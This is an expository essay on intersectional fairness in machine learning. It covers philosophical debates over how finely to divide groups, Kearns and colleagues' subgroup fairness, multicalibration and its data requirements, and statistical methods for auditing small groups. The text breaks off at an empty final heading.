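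The example depends on each combination of sex, race and orientation holding a single person, which is unusual. If any combination contained both positive and negative people, a program could score each combination by its own share of positives. Those scores would be imperfect but calibrated for the combinations, and Stewart proves that this calibration carries over to each separate classification. With a fixed list of attributes, this conflict can arise only when the combinations are so fine that everybody within each one turns out the same way. Stewart also observes a drawback of scoring people by their group, which is that an innocent person in a group with many reoffenders gets a higher risk score than an equally innocent person in a group with few.

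If the list of classifications is open, there is no such way out. Stewart proves that a program calibrated for every possible division of the population must be perfect, because one of those divisions separates a single person from everybody else, and a score for one person is calibrated only if it is 1 or 0 and correct. A tolerance doesn't help much, because if calibration may be off by up to 0.05 in every group, each person's score must still be within 0.05 of that person's actual outcome. Equal error rates across every division require the program to give the same score to all people with the same outcome. It can do that by separating positive from negative people perfectly, or by giving everybody the same score, which doesn't help a decision-maker tell them apart.

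Conflicts can also arise between a group and its own subgroups. *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes* (2021) concerns programs that reconstruct a clear image from a degraded one. One of its fairness conditions requires that people in every group be equally likely to come out looking like members of their own group. Suppose this happens for 80% of faces in each of three groups, South Asian, East Asian and white, and that half of the failures among Asian faces turn one Asian group into the other. Then 90% of Asian faces still come out Asian, so the program treats Asians as a whole better than white people. The paper proves that no program can satisfy the condition for these three groups and Asians as a whole when it cannot perfectly distinguish South Asian from East Asian faces in the degraded images. For ordinary rates, fairness to the finer groups guarantees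 fairness to the broader one, but here a reconstruction that counts as a failure for South Asians can count as a success for Asians. An auditor has to choose a level, and the paper notes that several levels could be equally valid.

### When groups dissolve into individuals

People who fight discrimination need groups for a different purpose, which is to describe what is happening to them. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young argued in 1994 that unless we regard women as a group in some sense, we cannot understand oppression as "a systematic, structured, institutional process". A woman passed over for promotion may blame a bad manager or bad luck, and she can see a pattern only by comparing herself with other women. In 2002 the legal scholar Nancy Ehrenreich warned that identity groups tend to split until there is "no hope of any coherent category other than the individual". At that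 point, she argued, nobody can criticise hierarchies of power between groups, because no groups are left. Gasdaglis and Madva, who quote both writers, aim to take the worry further.

In one hypothetical case, twelve Asian-American women bring a joint claim of race-based sexual harassment. The employer's lawyers accept that race and sex interact, but add that class, ancestry, sexuality and language do too. Some of the women have Vietnamese heritage and others Chinese. Some come from middle-class families and others from working-class ones, some are queer and others straight, and some speak only English at home. If every such difference changes what discrimination is, the lawyers say, then no two of these women have suffered the same discrimination, so they have no common claim. Taken to its limit, this reasoning leaves no protected class at all. The judges in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors*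 had feared the opposite problem, that recognising combined groups would open "the hackneyed Pandora's box" and produce too many protected classes.

The lawyers' argument succeeds only if people must be alike in every relevant respect to suffer the same wrong. A court could reply that one supervisor harassed all twelve women because of one stereotype about Asian women, however else they differed. Gasdaglis and Madva, who do not side with the employer, use the case to argue against treating intersectionality as a general law under which every category always changes the nature of every other. They also call it "ludicrous" to require plaintiffs to match on every protected category, down to age and religious denomination.

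Some social scientists answer that claims about women or Black women are rough generalisations, which everyone expects to fail in smaller groups. Gasdaglis and Madva object that generalisations about a whole group tend to describe its better-off members, and that adding a caveat does not change this or make people at the margins, such as disabled members of the group, any more visible.

The individual is not a natural place to stop either. Gasdaglis and Madva describe a woman, Reema, whose interests and disadvantages change as she finds or loses work, grows older, has children or moves to another neighbourhood. Her situation can change even within a day, because being the only member of a minority in a room is different from being one of many. They ask whether the logic of division ends in "isolated, atomic space-time points". An audit stops at single people because its data contain one row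 per person. But each row describes a person at one moment, and a program that refuses Reema while she is unemployed might have accepted her a month earlier. Stopping at individuals is therefore also a choice about which differences to ignore.

### Continue or stop

Kong combines these problems into a dilemma for everyone who defines intersectional fairness as equal rates between groups. In her example, a company trains a hiring program on 25 years of applications. It counts employees as successful if they stayed at least four years and were promoted at least once. Most of the successful employees were white men. The company rarely promoted Asian women, and many of them left, so the program learns to prefer white men to Asian women. The usual remedy is to divide applicants by race and gender and give each group about the same chance.

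Suppose the company's records also show that most Asian men with work visas and degrees from universities on the US East Coast were successful, while few Asian men with US citizenship and West Coast degrees were. The program will learn to favor the visa holders by the same process that led it to reject Asian women. Kong asks whether the company should then protect Asian male citizens with West Coast degrees as well. Their low success rate might be a coincidence, whereas discrimination explains the rate for Asian women, but a method that uses only attributes and success rates cannot distinguish the two cases.

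If the company keeps dividing groups, it ends up with more groups than it can check and too few people in each. Eventually it ends up with a rule about individuals that no longer mentions Asian women.

If the company stops, it must explain why it stopped there. Computer scientists usually answer that it should protect groups that are large enough to measure or that an algorithm can identify efficiently. Kong objects that some groups are small in the data because of the very oppression the audit is supposed to detect. In her view, leaving them out is another form of fairness gerrymandering. Checking race but not gender is arbitrary to somebody concerned about Black women, just as checking only race and gender is to somebody concerned about class and disability.

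Kong argues that statistics cannot settle which groups are relevant, because someone has already decided what to record. She cites Sasha Costanza-Chock, a nonbinary scholar who describes going through airport security. The operator of the body scanner has to press a button for "male" or "female", and the machine flags Costanza-Chock's body as anomalous either way. The system has no category for nonbinary people, so an auditor could compare false alarm rates for men and women in every racial group and never find this problem, which can't be measured until society recognises the group.

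Wu and colleagues raised the same question in 2025 about the method of Kearns and colleagues. Even if an algorithm can find the best classifier that is fair to a large class of groups, they find it unclear "at what point we stop considering further intersection between subgroups". They see no adequate moral justification for ignoring intersections altogether. They also warn that adding a thousand or more constraints could make the solution worse or leave no solution at all. It is more likely that only useless classifiers would be left, because a classifier that refuses everybody has equal rates in every group.

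The dilemma leads Kong to turn from groups to structures. It is strongest against people who stop dividing without giving a reason, or who give only a technical one. She shows that any line between relevant and irrelevant groups can be challenged as arbitrary, but not that every line is arbitrary. Her own example contains a possible reason for drawing one. Suppose the company investigates and finds that most of its West Coast graduates worked in an office that closed after three years, while managers repeatedly passed over Asian women who were ready for promotion. It would have grounds to protect the women and not the graduates, although both groups had equally poor records in the data.

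## Protecting every group that a learning algorithm can find

Kearns and colleagues offer an answer to Kong's dilemma that does not depend on anybody's list of groups. They choose a kind of simple rule and protect every group that such a rule can pick out from people's protected attributes. This class of groups can be infinite. It might contain every combination of the attributes, or every group defined by a weighted sum of them with a cutoff. Groups outside the class, such as the people a program happened to misclassify, have no guarantee.

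Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) independently reached a similar rule in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*. They defend it by considering what developers could have known. Suppose a bank's program predicts who will repay a loan, and years later an auditor finds a set of borrowers who repaid much more often than predicted. The developers may have overlooked these people, or the borrowers may have been lucky. The researchers hold developers responsible for every group that somebody could have identified efficiently from the data available at the time. A stricter rule that covered all groups would require perfect predictions.

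### Population share times disparity

Kearns and colleagues call a program fair if

α(g) × β(g) ≤ γ, for every group g in the class

Here α is the group's share of the population, β is the gap between the group's rate and the overall rate, and γ is the tolerance. For the applicants in the previous section who were disabled and over 60, α and β are both 0.2, so their product is 0.04. At the overall rate of 50%, 100 of these 200 people would have been accepted instead of 60. This shortfall of 40 is 4% of all 1,000 applicants. The tolerance caps the size of a group's shortfall or surplus as a share of the population.

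The factor α relaxes the standard as groups get smaller. With a tolerance of 0.01, the limits are as follows.

| Group's share of the population | Largest disparity allowed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 points |
| 20% | 5 points |
| 10% | 10 points |
| 2% | 50 points |
| 1% or less | no limit |

Kearns and colleagues include α because rates in small groups are unreliable. In a sample of 10,000 people with an acceptance rate of 50%, the standard error of the observed rate is about 1.1 percentage points for a group of 2,000 and 5 points for a group of 100. Multiplying each error by the group's share of the sample gives 0.0022 and 0.0005. Both are well below 0.01, so the auditor can use one tolerance for every group without mistaking noise for unfairness.

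For false positive rates, α is the share of the whole population that is both in the group and truly negative. If a group makes up 1.5% of the population and 60% of its members are truly negative, its α is 0.009.

Another way to find a badly treated group is to compare the people a program accepts with the people it refuses. In the example, applicants who are disabled and over 60 make up 12% of those accepted and 28% of those refused, a gap of 16 points. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* proves that this gap always equals the size-weighted disparity divided by the product of the overall acceptance and refusal rates, here 0.04 / (0.5 × 0.5). The divisor is the same for every group, so the same group is worst by both measures.

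### VC dimension and the data an audit needs

The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures how flexibly a class of groups can divide a set of people. It is the largest number of people from whom the class can pick out every possible subset.

The class of groups of the form "everyone over a certain age" has a VC dimension of 1. It can include or exclude any single person, since a cutoff of 30 includes a 40-year-old and a cutoff of 50 leaves her out, but no cutoff selects only the younger of two people. For groups of the form "everyone between two ages", the VC dimension is 2, because no age range can include the youngest and oldest of three people and skip the one in the middle. It is 19 for groups defined by a cutoff on a weighted sum of 18 attributes. For the class of all possible groups, it is the size of the population.

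If a class can pick out every subset of the people in the data, it can pick out exactly those whom the program got wrong, which is the overfitting described earlier. A low VC dimension prevents this. A set of 1,000 people has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ subsets, but if their ages all differ, age cutoffs can pick out only 1,001 of those subsets and age ranges about 500,000. In general, a class with VC dimension d can pick out at most roughly nᵈ subsets of n people. With far fewer subsets, a large disparity is less likely to appear by chance, and in a big enough sample one almost never does.

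Kearns and colleagues prove that an auditor can estimate the weighted disparity of every group in the class at once, to within a margin ε. The number of people needed grows roughly as d/ε², where d is the VC dimension of the class, so doubling d doubles the number and halving ε quadruples it. If developers train the program on the same data, they must add to d the VC dimension of the set of classifiers they choose from. An infinite class of groups can therefore need only a moderate amount of data, if its VC dimension is small.

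### The game between a learner and an auditor

Kearns and colleagues also show how to train a program that meets the standard. They treat training as a game between two algorithms, a learner that chooses classifiers to lower a score and an auditor that chooses groups to raise it. The score is the classifier's error rate plus a penalty for any group whose weighted disparity exceeds γ. They apply the simpler of their two versions of the game to false positive rates.

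1. The learner starts with some classifier.
2. The auditor considers the mixture of all classifiers chosen so far and searches the class for the group with the largest weighted disparity. If that disparity exceeds γ, the auditor imposes a penalty for the group. Otherwise it imposes none.
3. The learner averages the penalties from all rounds so far and turns them into a price for each mistake. Suppose a group has too many false positives, contains 20% of the truly negative people and has an average penalty of 2. A false positive then costs 2.6 for a member of the group and 0.6 for anybody else, where it used to cost 1 for everybody.
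4. The learner trains a new classifier at these prices and adds it to the mixture, and the next round begins.

The final product is the whole mixture. For each new applicant, the program draws one of the classifiers at random and uses its decision.

The game would ideally run until it reached an equilibrium, where neither side can improve its score by changing strategy, but in practice it stops after a set number of rounds. If the learner adds random noise to its choices, the researchers prove that 4√n × ln(2/δ) / ν⁴ rounds are enough, where n is the number of people in the data, ν is the margin of error and δ is the probability of failure. By then, the mixture's error rate is within about ν of the best that any fair mixture could achieve, and no group exceeds the tolerance by more than a small multiple of ν. With 2,000 people, a margin of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives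 6.6 million rounds. For the simpler version, the proof guarantees an equilibrium only as the number of rounds grows without limit, so it doesn't give a number that is enough, but this version is much faster in practice. In the researchers' trial on 1,994 US communities, most runs had roughly settled after 8,000 rounds.

These guarantees assume that both players always find their best move. To do so, the auditor must solve the search problem that the previous section showed to be hard in the worst case. Kearns and colleagues used ordinary regression instead, which may miss a group. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* replaces the regression with an exact solver, which can take exponential time but always finds the worst-treated combination of attributes if it finishes. Whenever the solver proposes a classifier, the method looks for the worst-treated group, adds a constraint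 if that group is outside the tolerance, and solves the problem again. It stops when the worst-treated group is within the tolerance, often after adding fewer than ten constraints.

### Multicalibration

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues apply the same idea to programs that give probabilities. Suppose people in a poor community are unlikely on average to repay a mortgage, and a lender gives all of them the same low score. The score may be calibrated for the community as a whole, but it hurts the members who would have repaid. Multicalibration requires the scores to be calibrated within every group in a large class. If a simple rule picks out the qualified members, and the class includes the group it picks out, the lender has to score them accurately. The class might contain every combination of four attributes, or every group that a small decision tree can identify, and the attributes need not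 be protected ones.

To produce such scores, their method first gives everybody a score of 0.5. It then takes each group in turn and sorts its members into bands by score, such as 0.4 to 0.5. If the average score in a band differs from the share of its members with positive outcomes by more than the tolerance, the method shifts those members' scores by the difference to close the gap. It repeats this until no band in any group needs correcting.

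Because the groups overlap, correcting the scores of disabled people may spoil those of people over 60, and the method may have to return to a group it has already corrected. It might seem that this could go on forever. The proof that it cannot uses the squared error, (p − x)², where x is a person's score and p is that person's true probability of a positive outcome. Adding δ to the score reduces the squared error by 2δ(p − x) − δ². Now add this up over k people whose scores are too low by δ on average. The first term adds up to 2kδ² and the second to kδ², so

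reduction in total squared error = kδ²

Suppose 200 of 1,000 people have a score of 0.5 but an average true probability of 0.7. Correcting their scores reduces the total squared error by 200 × 0.04 = 8. When everybody's score was 0.5, each person's squared error was at most 0.25, so the total began at 250 or less. It cannot fall below zero, so the method can make at most 31 corrections of this size. If every correction covers at least 1% of the population and a gap of at least 0.1, there can be at most 2,500 corrections. This limit does not depend on the number of groups, although a larger class takes longer to search. When the method has to estimate the averages from data, the limit is higher but the argument is the same.

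Reusing the data causes a subtler problem. Each correction moves people between bands, so the method's later checks depend on its earlier results, and it may end up fitting chance patterns in the sample. To prevent this, the researchers reveal as little about the data as possible. The method submits its current average for a group and band, and unless that average is clearly wrong, it learns only that the average is close enough. The researchers also add random noise to the answers, a technique from data privacy.

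Because every correction reduces squared error, developers can start from any existing program and make it multicalibrated with almost no loss of accuracy. The researchers prove that the final program's mean squared error exceeds the original's by at most six times the tolerance. Requiring equal error rates can reduce accuracy much more. They illustrate the difference with a forecaster who gives a 0.8 chance of rain for each of ten days in one city and 0.2 in another. It rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second, so the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. On the days that stay dry, however, the forecast chance of rain is still 0.8 in the first city and 0.2 in the second. This is unfair by the standard of equal error rates, although nobody could have told in advance which days would be dry.

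Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that multicalibration does not address unfair data. In Kong's example, the company rarely promoted Asian women, so a program that accurately predicted promotion would give them low scores and could still be perfectly multicalibrated. Multicalibration also cannot help people whom the data do not distinguish. If a lender records only which community an applicant comes from, no rule can pick out the qualified members of that community.

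### How much data multicalibration needs

The amount of data needed depends on the permitted error ε. By the measure now in common use, the 2017 method needs about 1/ε⁷ people. Later methods reduced this to 1/ε⁴, and a 2025 algorithm can be adapted to need only 1/ε³. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that no method can do substantially better. Calibration without groups needs only about 1/ε². Ignoring constants and slowly growing factors, an error of 0.05 requires 400 people without groups and 8,000 with them, and an error of 0.01 requires 10,000 without groups and a million with them.

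The proof uses a hypothetical population in which the true probability rises with a single attribute in about 1/ε uneven steps. A program can be multicalibrated on a small number of carefully chosen groups only if it gets nearly every step right. To do that, it has to distinguish between an enormous number of almost identical patterns of steps, which takes data from about 1/ε³ people.

Precision accounts for much more of the extra data than the number of groups does, because that number affects the amount of data only through its logarithm. Going from a thousand groups to a million doubles that logarithm. If the list of groups is short and stays fixed as ε shrinks, the requirement falls back to 1/ε², because developers can divide the population by combination of group memberships and predict the average for each combination. Ten groups produce at most 1,024 combinations.

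*Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) proves a matching result for programs that make predictions one at a time and learn each outcome afterwards. For the hardest sequences of outcomes, the average error after T predictions cannot fall faster than about 1/T^(1/3), so it is around 0.1 after a thousand predictions and 0.01 after a million, again ignoring constants. Algorithms from 2025 come close to this rate. Ordinary calibration is slightly easier, because a forecaster can let overestimates for some people cancel underestimates for others with the same score. The proof prevents this cancellation with only three groups: people whose scores are well above their true probability, people whose scores are well below it, and everybody else. These groups depend on the scores themselves. If groups depend only on people's attributes, the result requires more of them, and the number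 grows slowly with T.

*Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026) extends the bounds on required data to quantities that a forecaster estimates in sequence, each conditional on the one before.

The 2017 definition measures errors relative to each group's size and sets a minimum share of the population, so every group above the minimum gets the same protection and smaller groups get none. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* instead multiplies each group's error by its share of the population, as Kearns and colleagues do. With an ε of 0.01, it therefore guarantees nothing for groups below 1% of the population, even if the developers have a million records.

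### Choosing the class

Somebody still has to choose the attributes and the kind of rule, and a different choice can change whether a program passes. The program described earlier accepts only people with an even number of ten attributes, and its disparities appear only in the full combinations. Each full combination has a disparity of 0.5 but contains only 1/1,024 of the population, so its weighted disparity is about 0.0005. With a tolerance of 0.01, the program passes for every combination of attributes, even though it decides every case on protected attributes alone. If the class of groups also includes people with an odd number of these attributes, that group's weighted disparity is 0.25 and the program fails badly.

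Hébert-Johnson and colleagues could reply that developers should use the richest class they can search, and that nobody could have found the groups beyond it. This answers the charge of arbitrariness well, but it makes fairness depend on technology. A better search method would enlarge the class, so a program that was fair one year might not be fair the next. The reply also leaves open whether the groups that are easy to find are the ones that matter morally. A weighted sum with a cutoff can combine parts of several unrelated groups, which is one reason *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* mostly uses plain combinations of attributes.

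### Small groups and minimal justice

Himmelreich and colleagues object that size weighting violates what they call minimal justice, the principle that the standard of fairness should not be lower for some groups, such as those with a history of discrimination. This principle requires only that disadvantaged groups get the same weight as everybody else, not extra weight. Under the rule of Kearns and colleagues, a group one-tenth the size may suffer a disparity ten times larger. With a tolerance of 0.01, a program could pass even if it were wrong about every member of a group that makes up less than 1% of the population and right about everybody else. In a country of 50 million, such a group could have nearly half a million members.

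The weighting can also discourage data collection. In an example from Himmelreich and colleagues, a program is 85% accurate overall but only 15% accurate for one group, a disparity of 0.7. If the group makes up 1% of the data, its weighted disparity is 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007. If the developers collect more data on the group until it makes up 20%, and the program gets no better, the weighted disparity rises to 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. (The published figure, 0.014, is a slip.) With any tolerance between 0.007 and 0.14, the program would pass before the developers collected the data and fail afterwards. The example holds overall accuracy at 85%, but it would fall to about 72% as the group's share grew. The weighted disparity would then be about 0.11, still about sixteen times the original figure.

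To test this, they trained models on standard benchmark datasets and looked at groups making up at most 10% of the people. To imitate gradual data collection, they kept only a tenth of a group's records, then two tenths and so on, retraining the model each time. They present results for four datasets. As a group's records were added, the weighted disparity rose for every small group in the census and banking data. For nearly all the small groups in the medical and Titanic data, it rose throughout or at first. When they instead thinned out the whole dataset, so that each group's share stayed about the same, the weighted disparity was steady in the census data and tended to fall in the other three as the data grew.

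The rise is partly arithmetic. Using all of a small group's records instead of a tenth of them multiplies its share of the dataset almost tenfold, so the measure can fall only if the disparity shrinks by nearly 90%. In the experiment, the extra data did not usually improve the models that much. A defender of size weighting could reply that α is the group's share of the population, not of the dataset. An auditor who knows the true share from a census can use it however many records the developers collect, which removes the incentive. Such a figure is less likely to exist for groups that official statistics do not record.

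Correcting α in this way does nothing for groups that really are small. The main defence here is the one Kearns and colleagues give, that nobody can estimate disparities reliably without some allowance for group size. They are right that an auditor cannot hold a group of five people to the same observed rates as a group of 5,000. But an auditor who does not know how the program treats the small group is not justified in calling it fair to that group, and could instead report that the data are insufficient. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* accepts that neglecting such groups makes the technical approach inadequate, but maintains that every group that can be checked is still worth checking.

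The estimation argument also does not justify making protection depend on a group's share of the population, since the reliability of an estimate depends on the number of people in the group. In data on 10 million people, a group with a 0.5% share has 50,000 members, enough to measure its acceptance rate to within a fraction of a point. With a tolerance of 0.01, the program could still refuse every one of them. The auditor could limit this group's disparity to 10 points by lowering the tolerance to 0.0005, but a group with half the population could then deviate by only a tenth of a point. An auditor could avoid this by setting a minimum number of members and applying the same limit on disparity to every group above it. The minimum would depend on how small a disparity the auditor wants to detect.

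## Stopping where the data no longer support a further division

One stopping rule is to keep dividing groups only while the data can distinguish real disparities from chance. How small a group the auditor can usefully check then depends on how small a disparity the auditor wants to detect. Another rule is to stop once a combination of attributes has no effect beyond those of the single attributes. Both rules let the auditor decide from the data instead of having to defend a list of favoured groups. They can give different answers, because a large group may have a clear disparity that the separate effects of race and sex fully explain.

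### Chance and the number of tests

Suppose a program accepts 50% of all applicants but only 12 of 40 disabled women, or 30%. The standard error of that rate is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 40), about 7 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the rate, from 16% to 44%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in about 95% of samples. Since this one excludes 50%, the auditor has evidence of a real disparity. If the program had accepted 3 of 10 disabled women, the rate would be the same, but the interval would run from 2% to 58%. That range includes 50%, so the auditor couldn't tell whether there was a disparity.

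Testing many groups calls for more caution. If a program is perfectly fair and an auditor tests each of the 2,592 European groups that Himmelreich and colleagues count at the 5% level, about 130 will appear to be treated unfairly just by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%. Each confidence interval must then extend 4.27 standard errors either way instead of 1.96. For the 40 disabled women, the interval would run from 0% to 61% and would no longer be evidence of unfairness. Restoring its original width would take almost five times as many people.

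The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary when groups overlap, because an unlucky sample of Black women is probably also an unlucky sample of Black women over 40. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) uses the bootstrap to account for this overlap.

1. Draw a new sample of the same size from the audit data, with replacement, so that some people appear twice and others not at all.
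2. For every group, calculate how far its disparity in the new sample lies from its disparity in the original data.
3. Multiply each of these errors by a weight that is smaller for smaller groups, and note the largest result.
4. Repeat this many times, and find the value that only 5% of the largest results exceed.

This value sets the margin of error for every group. Without the weights, tiny groups would dominate step 3 and every group would get their enormous margin. In the version that Cherian and Candès recommend, the margin grows as in an ordinary confidence interval for groups above a minimum share of the data, such as 1%, so a group a quarter the size of another has twice the margin. Below that minimum, a group a quarter the size of another has sixteen times the margin. The auditor can still include small groups but learns almost nothing about them.

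In one test on artificial data, a program gave ranges that were supposed to contain the right answer 90% of the time. Cherian and Candès used 4,000 cases to check the ranges on 1,275 overlapping stretches of a five-unit scale at once. They could still say with 95% confidence that the ranges contained the right answer at least 80.2% of the time on every one-unit stretch.

They use a looser standard for accusing a program of unfairness than for clearing it, because they consider a false alarm less serious than a false certificate. For accusations, they limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected proportion of flags that are wrong. They applied this to COMPAS, with 6,781 defendants in 58 groups defined by race, sex and age, and flagged groups whose false positive rate was more than 5 percentage points above average. They set the limit at 10%, so on average at most about one flag in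 ten should be wrong.

### Fair until shown unfair, or unfair until shown fair

When the data are inconclusive, somebody has to get the benefit of the doubt. Himmelreich and colleagues set out two tests, one for an optimist and one for a pessimist. Both begin with a minimum level of performance c, such as 70% accuracy. The optimist presumes that the program is fair, and gives this up only if, for some group G,

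m(G) + 1.64 × √(m(G)(1 − m(G)) / n) < c

where m(G) is the observed accuracy for the group and n is the number of people in it. The pessimist presumes that the program is unfair until, for every group,

m(G) − 1.64 × √(m(G)(1 − m(G)) / n) > c

The multiplier is 1.64 rather than 1.96 because each test is one-sided. With c at 70%, the tests give these results for single groups.

| People in group | Observed accuracy | Plausible range | Optimist | Pessimist |
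|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 67% | 65% to 69% | unfair | unfair |
| 1,000 | 73% | 71% to 75% | fair | fair |
| 10 | 50% | 24% to 76% | fair | unfair |
| 10 | 80% | 59% to 100% | fair | unfair |

The two usually agree for large groups, but for small groups the result depends on the presumption. Each test also yields a score, the highest c at which the program passes. In data on credit-card default, the optimist's score was 82%, because of 2,771 men in their forties, and the pessimist's was 70%, because of 12 women in their seventies.

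The optimist needs to correct for multiple tests, since every extra group adds another chance of a false accusation. The pessimist doesn't need this correction, because a program that is truly below c for one group has at most about a 5% chance of passing for that group, however many others the auditor tests. But under the pessimist's approach, a fair program becomes more likely to fail as groups are added. If it has a 95% chance of passing for each of 100 separate groups, its chance of passing for all of them is about 0.6%.

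Both tests replace equality with sufficiency, the view that everybody should have enough. Because c is the same for every group, they satisfy minimal justice, which size weighting violates. Developers also can't improve their score by making a program worse for the groups it serves best, as they can when the goal is equal rates. However, a program that is 99% accurate for white men and 75% accurate for Black women passes when c is 70%, if both groups are large. Anyone who thinks the 24-point gap is itself unjust will not accept this. The choice of c also has to be justified.

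Himmelreich and colleagues acknowledge that the optimist's test can favor having less data. The program passes for the group of ten with 50% accuracy, but it would fail if the developers collected data on 1,000 more members and the accuracy stayed the same. To see whether this happens in practice, the researchers restored the decisive group's records in steps on 18 datasets, as in their test of size weighting. The optimist's score tended to rise as the data grew, so the improvement in the program usually outweighed the loss of the benefit of the doubt. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because about two thirds of the records used to score each model were also in its training data. A developer who suspects that a program fails a small group would also still have a reason not to collect more data on that group.

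### Separate tests for large and small groups

The standard error formula fails for very small groups. If a program classifies both members of a group of two correctly, m(G) is 1, the standard error is zero, and the group passes even the pessimist's test with a lower bound of 100%.

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* avoids this by using two methods. An auditor compares a group's acceptance rate with everyone else's, and counts the people accepted and refused on each side. If all four counts are at least 30, the usual interval is reliable. Otherwise the auditor uses a Bayesian method, which starts from a prior, an assumption about the rates before seeing any data. The default prior is equivalent to adding one imaginary person to each of the four counts. The auditor then simulates many pairs of rates that are plausible given the prior and the data, and takes the middle 95% of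 the differences between the two rates. If that range includes zero, the auditor finds no violation.

In the census income data, one intersectional group in the test set, girls under 18 whose race was recorded as "other", had only two members. The usual interval put their disparity between −20.4 and −19.2 percentage points, which is far too narrow for a sample of two. The bootstrap gave the same result because both girls had the same outcome, so resampling them never produced any variation. The Bayesian interval ran from −19 to +49 points.

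The method also gives the smallest group in which an auditor could detect discrimination. If a program refuses half the population, it must refuse at least nine members of a group of ten before the test finds a disadvantage. If it refuses 90%, the test cannot find a disadvantage in a group of fewer than 35 people, even if the program refuses all of them, because 35 refusals in a row would happen by chance about 2.5% of the time. The researchers call the area below such a minimum the "no-power" zone. Ferrara, one of the researchers, uses "resolution limit" for the smallest disparity that an auditor can detect in a group of a given size.

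In 20 random splits of the COMPAS data, a fixed tolerance of 10 points flagged one small group about half the time, while the new test gave the same result every time. On the census data, the new test also detected disparities in large groups that the fixed tolerance missed. But it is so sensitive that, with a million people in each of two groups and acceptance rates near 50%, it would count a gap of 0.2 points as a violation. An auditor therefore still needs a tolerance to decide which real disparities are big enough to matter.

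### The part of a disparity that chance cannot explain

A score can combine the size of a disparity with the strength of the evidence for it. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* defines a group's significant excess as the distance between zero and the confidence interval for its disparity. If the interval runs from ℓ to u,

significant excess = ℓ if ℓ > 0, −u if u < 0, and 0 otherwise

A disparity of −12 points with an interval from −20 to −4 has a significant excess of 4 points. The same disparity with an interval from −30 to 6 has none, because the interval includes zero. A program's overall score is the average excess across groups, so developers could improve their score by dividing more finely. If ten groups each have an excess of 4 points and the auditor adds 90 intersections too small to have a significant excess, the average falls to 0.4 although the program has not changed.

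The researchers also use the idea in training. Their method, SAFER, penalises disparities, but much less where the evidence is weak. They compared it with other methods at settings that roughly halved the average significant excess in true positive rates. The last two columns give the log loss, a measure of prediction error that is 0.693 for a program that gives everybody a probability of 50%.

| Data | Groups tested | Certified disparities after ordinary training | Log loss, SAFER | Log loss, best rival |
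|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 221 | 61 | 0.383 | 0.411 |
| COMPAS | 35 | 27 | 0.625 | 0.634 |
| German credit | 31 | 0.3 | 0.535 | 0.536 |

The numbers of groups and disparities are averages over random splits. SAFER did clearly better on the census data, slightly better on COMPAS and about the same on German credit. It had an advantage, since its training targets almost the same quantity that the researchers used to set the standard. Removing the allowance for weak evidence was more informative. On the German data, where there was almost nothing to certify, the log loss then rose from about 0.53 to 0.69. Correcting disparities that might have been noise had made the program nearly useless.

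### Setting small groups aside

Kim and colleagues take a simpler course and leave out intersections below a chosen share of the data, though developers can add every pair of attributes to the list of broad groups. The main term in their limit on sampling error, for yes-or-no decisions, is

√(2 ln(2nK) / s)

where n is the number of people, K the number of groups and s the size of the smallest group. With 10,000 people and 1,000 groups, it is 58 percentage points if the smallest group has 100 members and 18 points if it has 1,000. Typical errors are much smaller than these worst-case figures. The formula shows what developers gain by raising the minimum size, but they still have to choose it.

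*Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness* instead tolerates some severe unfairness as long as it is rare. Pick one of a program's decisions at random, then pick two people at random from those who received that decision, and compare their groups' probabilities of receiving it. Let U be the logarithm of the ratio, ignoring its sign. A program is "probably intersectionally fair" if

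Pr(U > ε) ≤ δ

With an ε of 0.223 and a δ of 0.05, for example, the ratio must lie between 0.8 and 1.25 in at least 95% of draws. The argument for allowing exceptions is that a guarantee for every tiny group could ruin a program's accuracy while helping almost nobody, and that a company might directly compensate the few people affected. Himmelreich and colleagues object that this applies equality only to most people.

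The definition has another weakness. Suppose a program refuses everyone in one group and half of everyone else. No accepted person belongs to that group, so the draws never involve its acceptance rate, only refusal rates, which differ by a factor of two. The program therefore satisfies the definition with an ε of 0.7 and a δ of zero, however large the group is.

### Borrowing from related groups

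An auditor can also keep a small group and supplement its data with information about similar people. Statisticians call this pooling, or borrowing strength. In a common form, the estimate for a group is

w × (the group's own rate) + (1 − w) × (the rate predicted from its single attributes)

The weight w on the group's own rate is V/(V + S), where V is the variance of true group rates around their predictions and S is the sampling variance of the group's own rate. Suppose a program accepts 2 of 20 disabled Black women, or 10%, and the auditor predicts 30% from the rates for disabled people, Black people and women. If true rates typically differ from predictions by 5 points and the sampling error is about 10 points, w is 25/(25 + 100), or 0.2, and the pooled estimate is 26%. With 2,000 disabled Black women and the same observed rate, w would be 0.96 and the estimate about 11%.

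Pooling reduces the average error across many groups. Foulds and colleagues used Bayesian models that pool data across groups to estimate differential fairness. Kim and colleagues object that such methods don't guarantee fairness for each individual attribute, which makes the results hard to explain to the public.

Cruder estimates depend heavily on the auditor's assumptions. One method adds a constant α to both the number of acceptances and the number of refusals in each group. If a program refuses all four members of a group, the estimated acceptance rate is 17% when α is 1 and 2% when α is 0.1. *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness* warns that, when most groups are nearly empty, α almost entirely determines the result. A group with no data gets an estimate of 50%, so if it is the worst-treated group, the audit will miss it.

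In the example of the 20 women, pooling moved the estimate most of the way to the value predicted from their attributes taken separately. This is sensible if combinations of attributes rarely have effects of their own, but intersectionality was introduced to describe cases where they do.

### Effects beyond the sum of the parts

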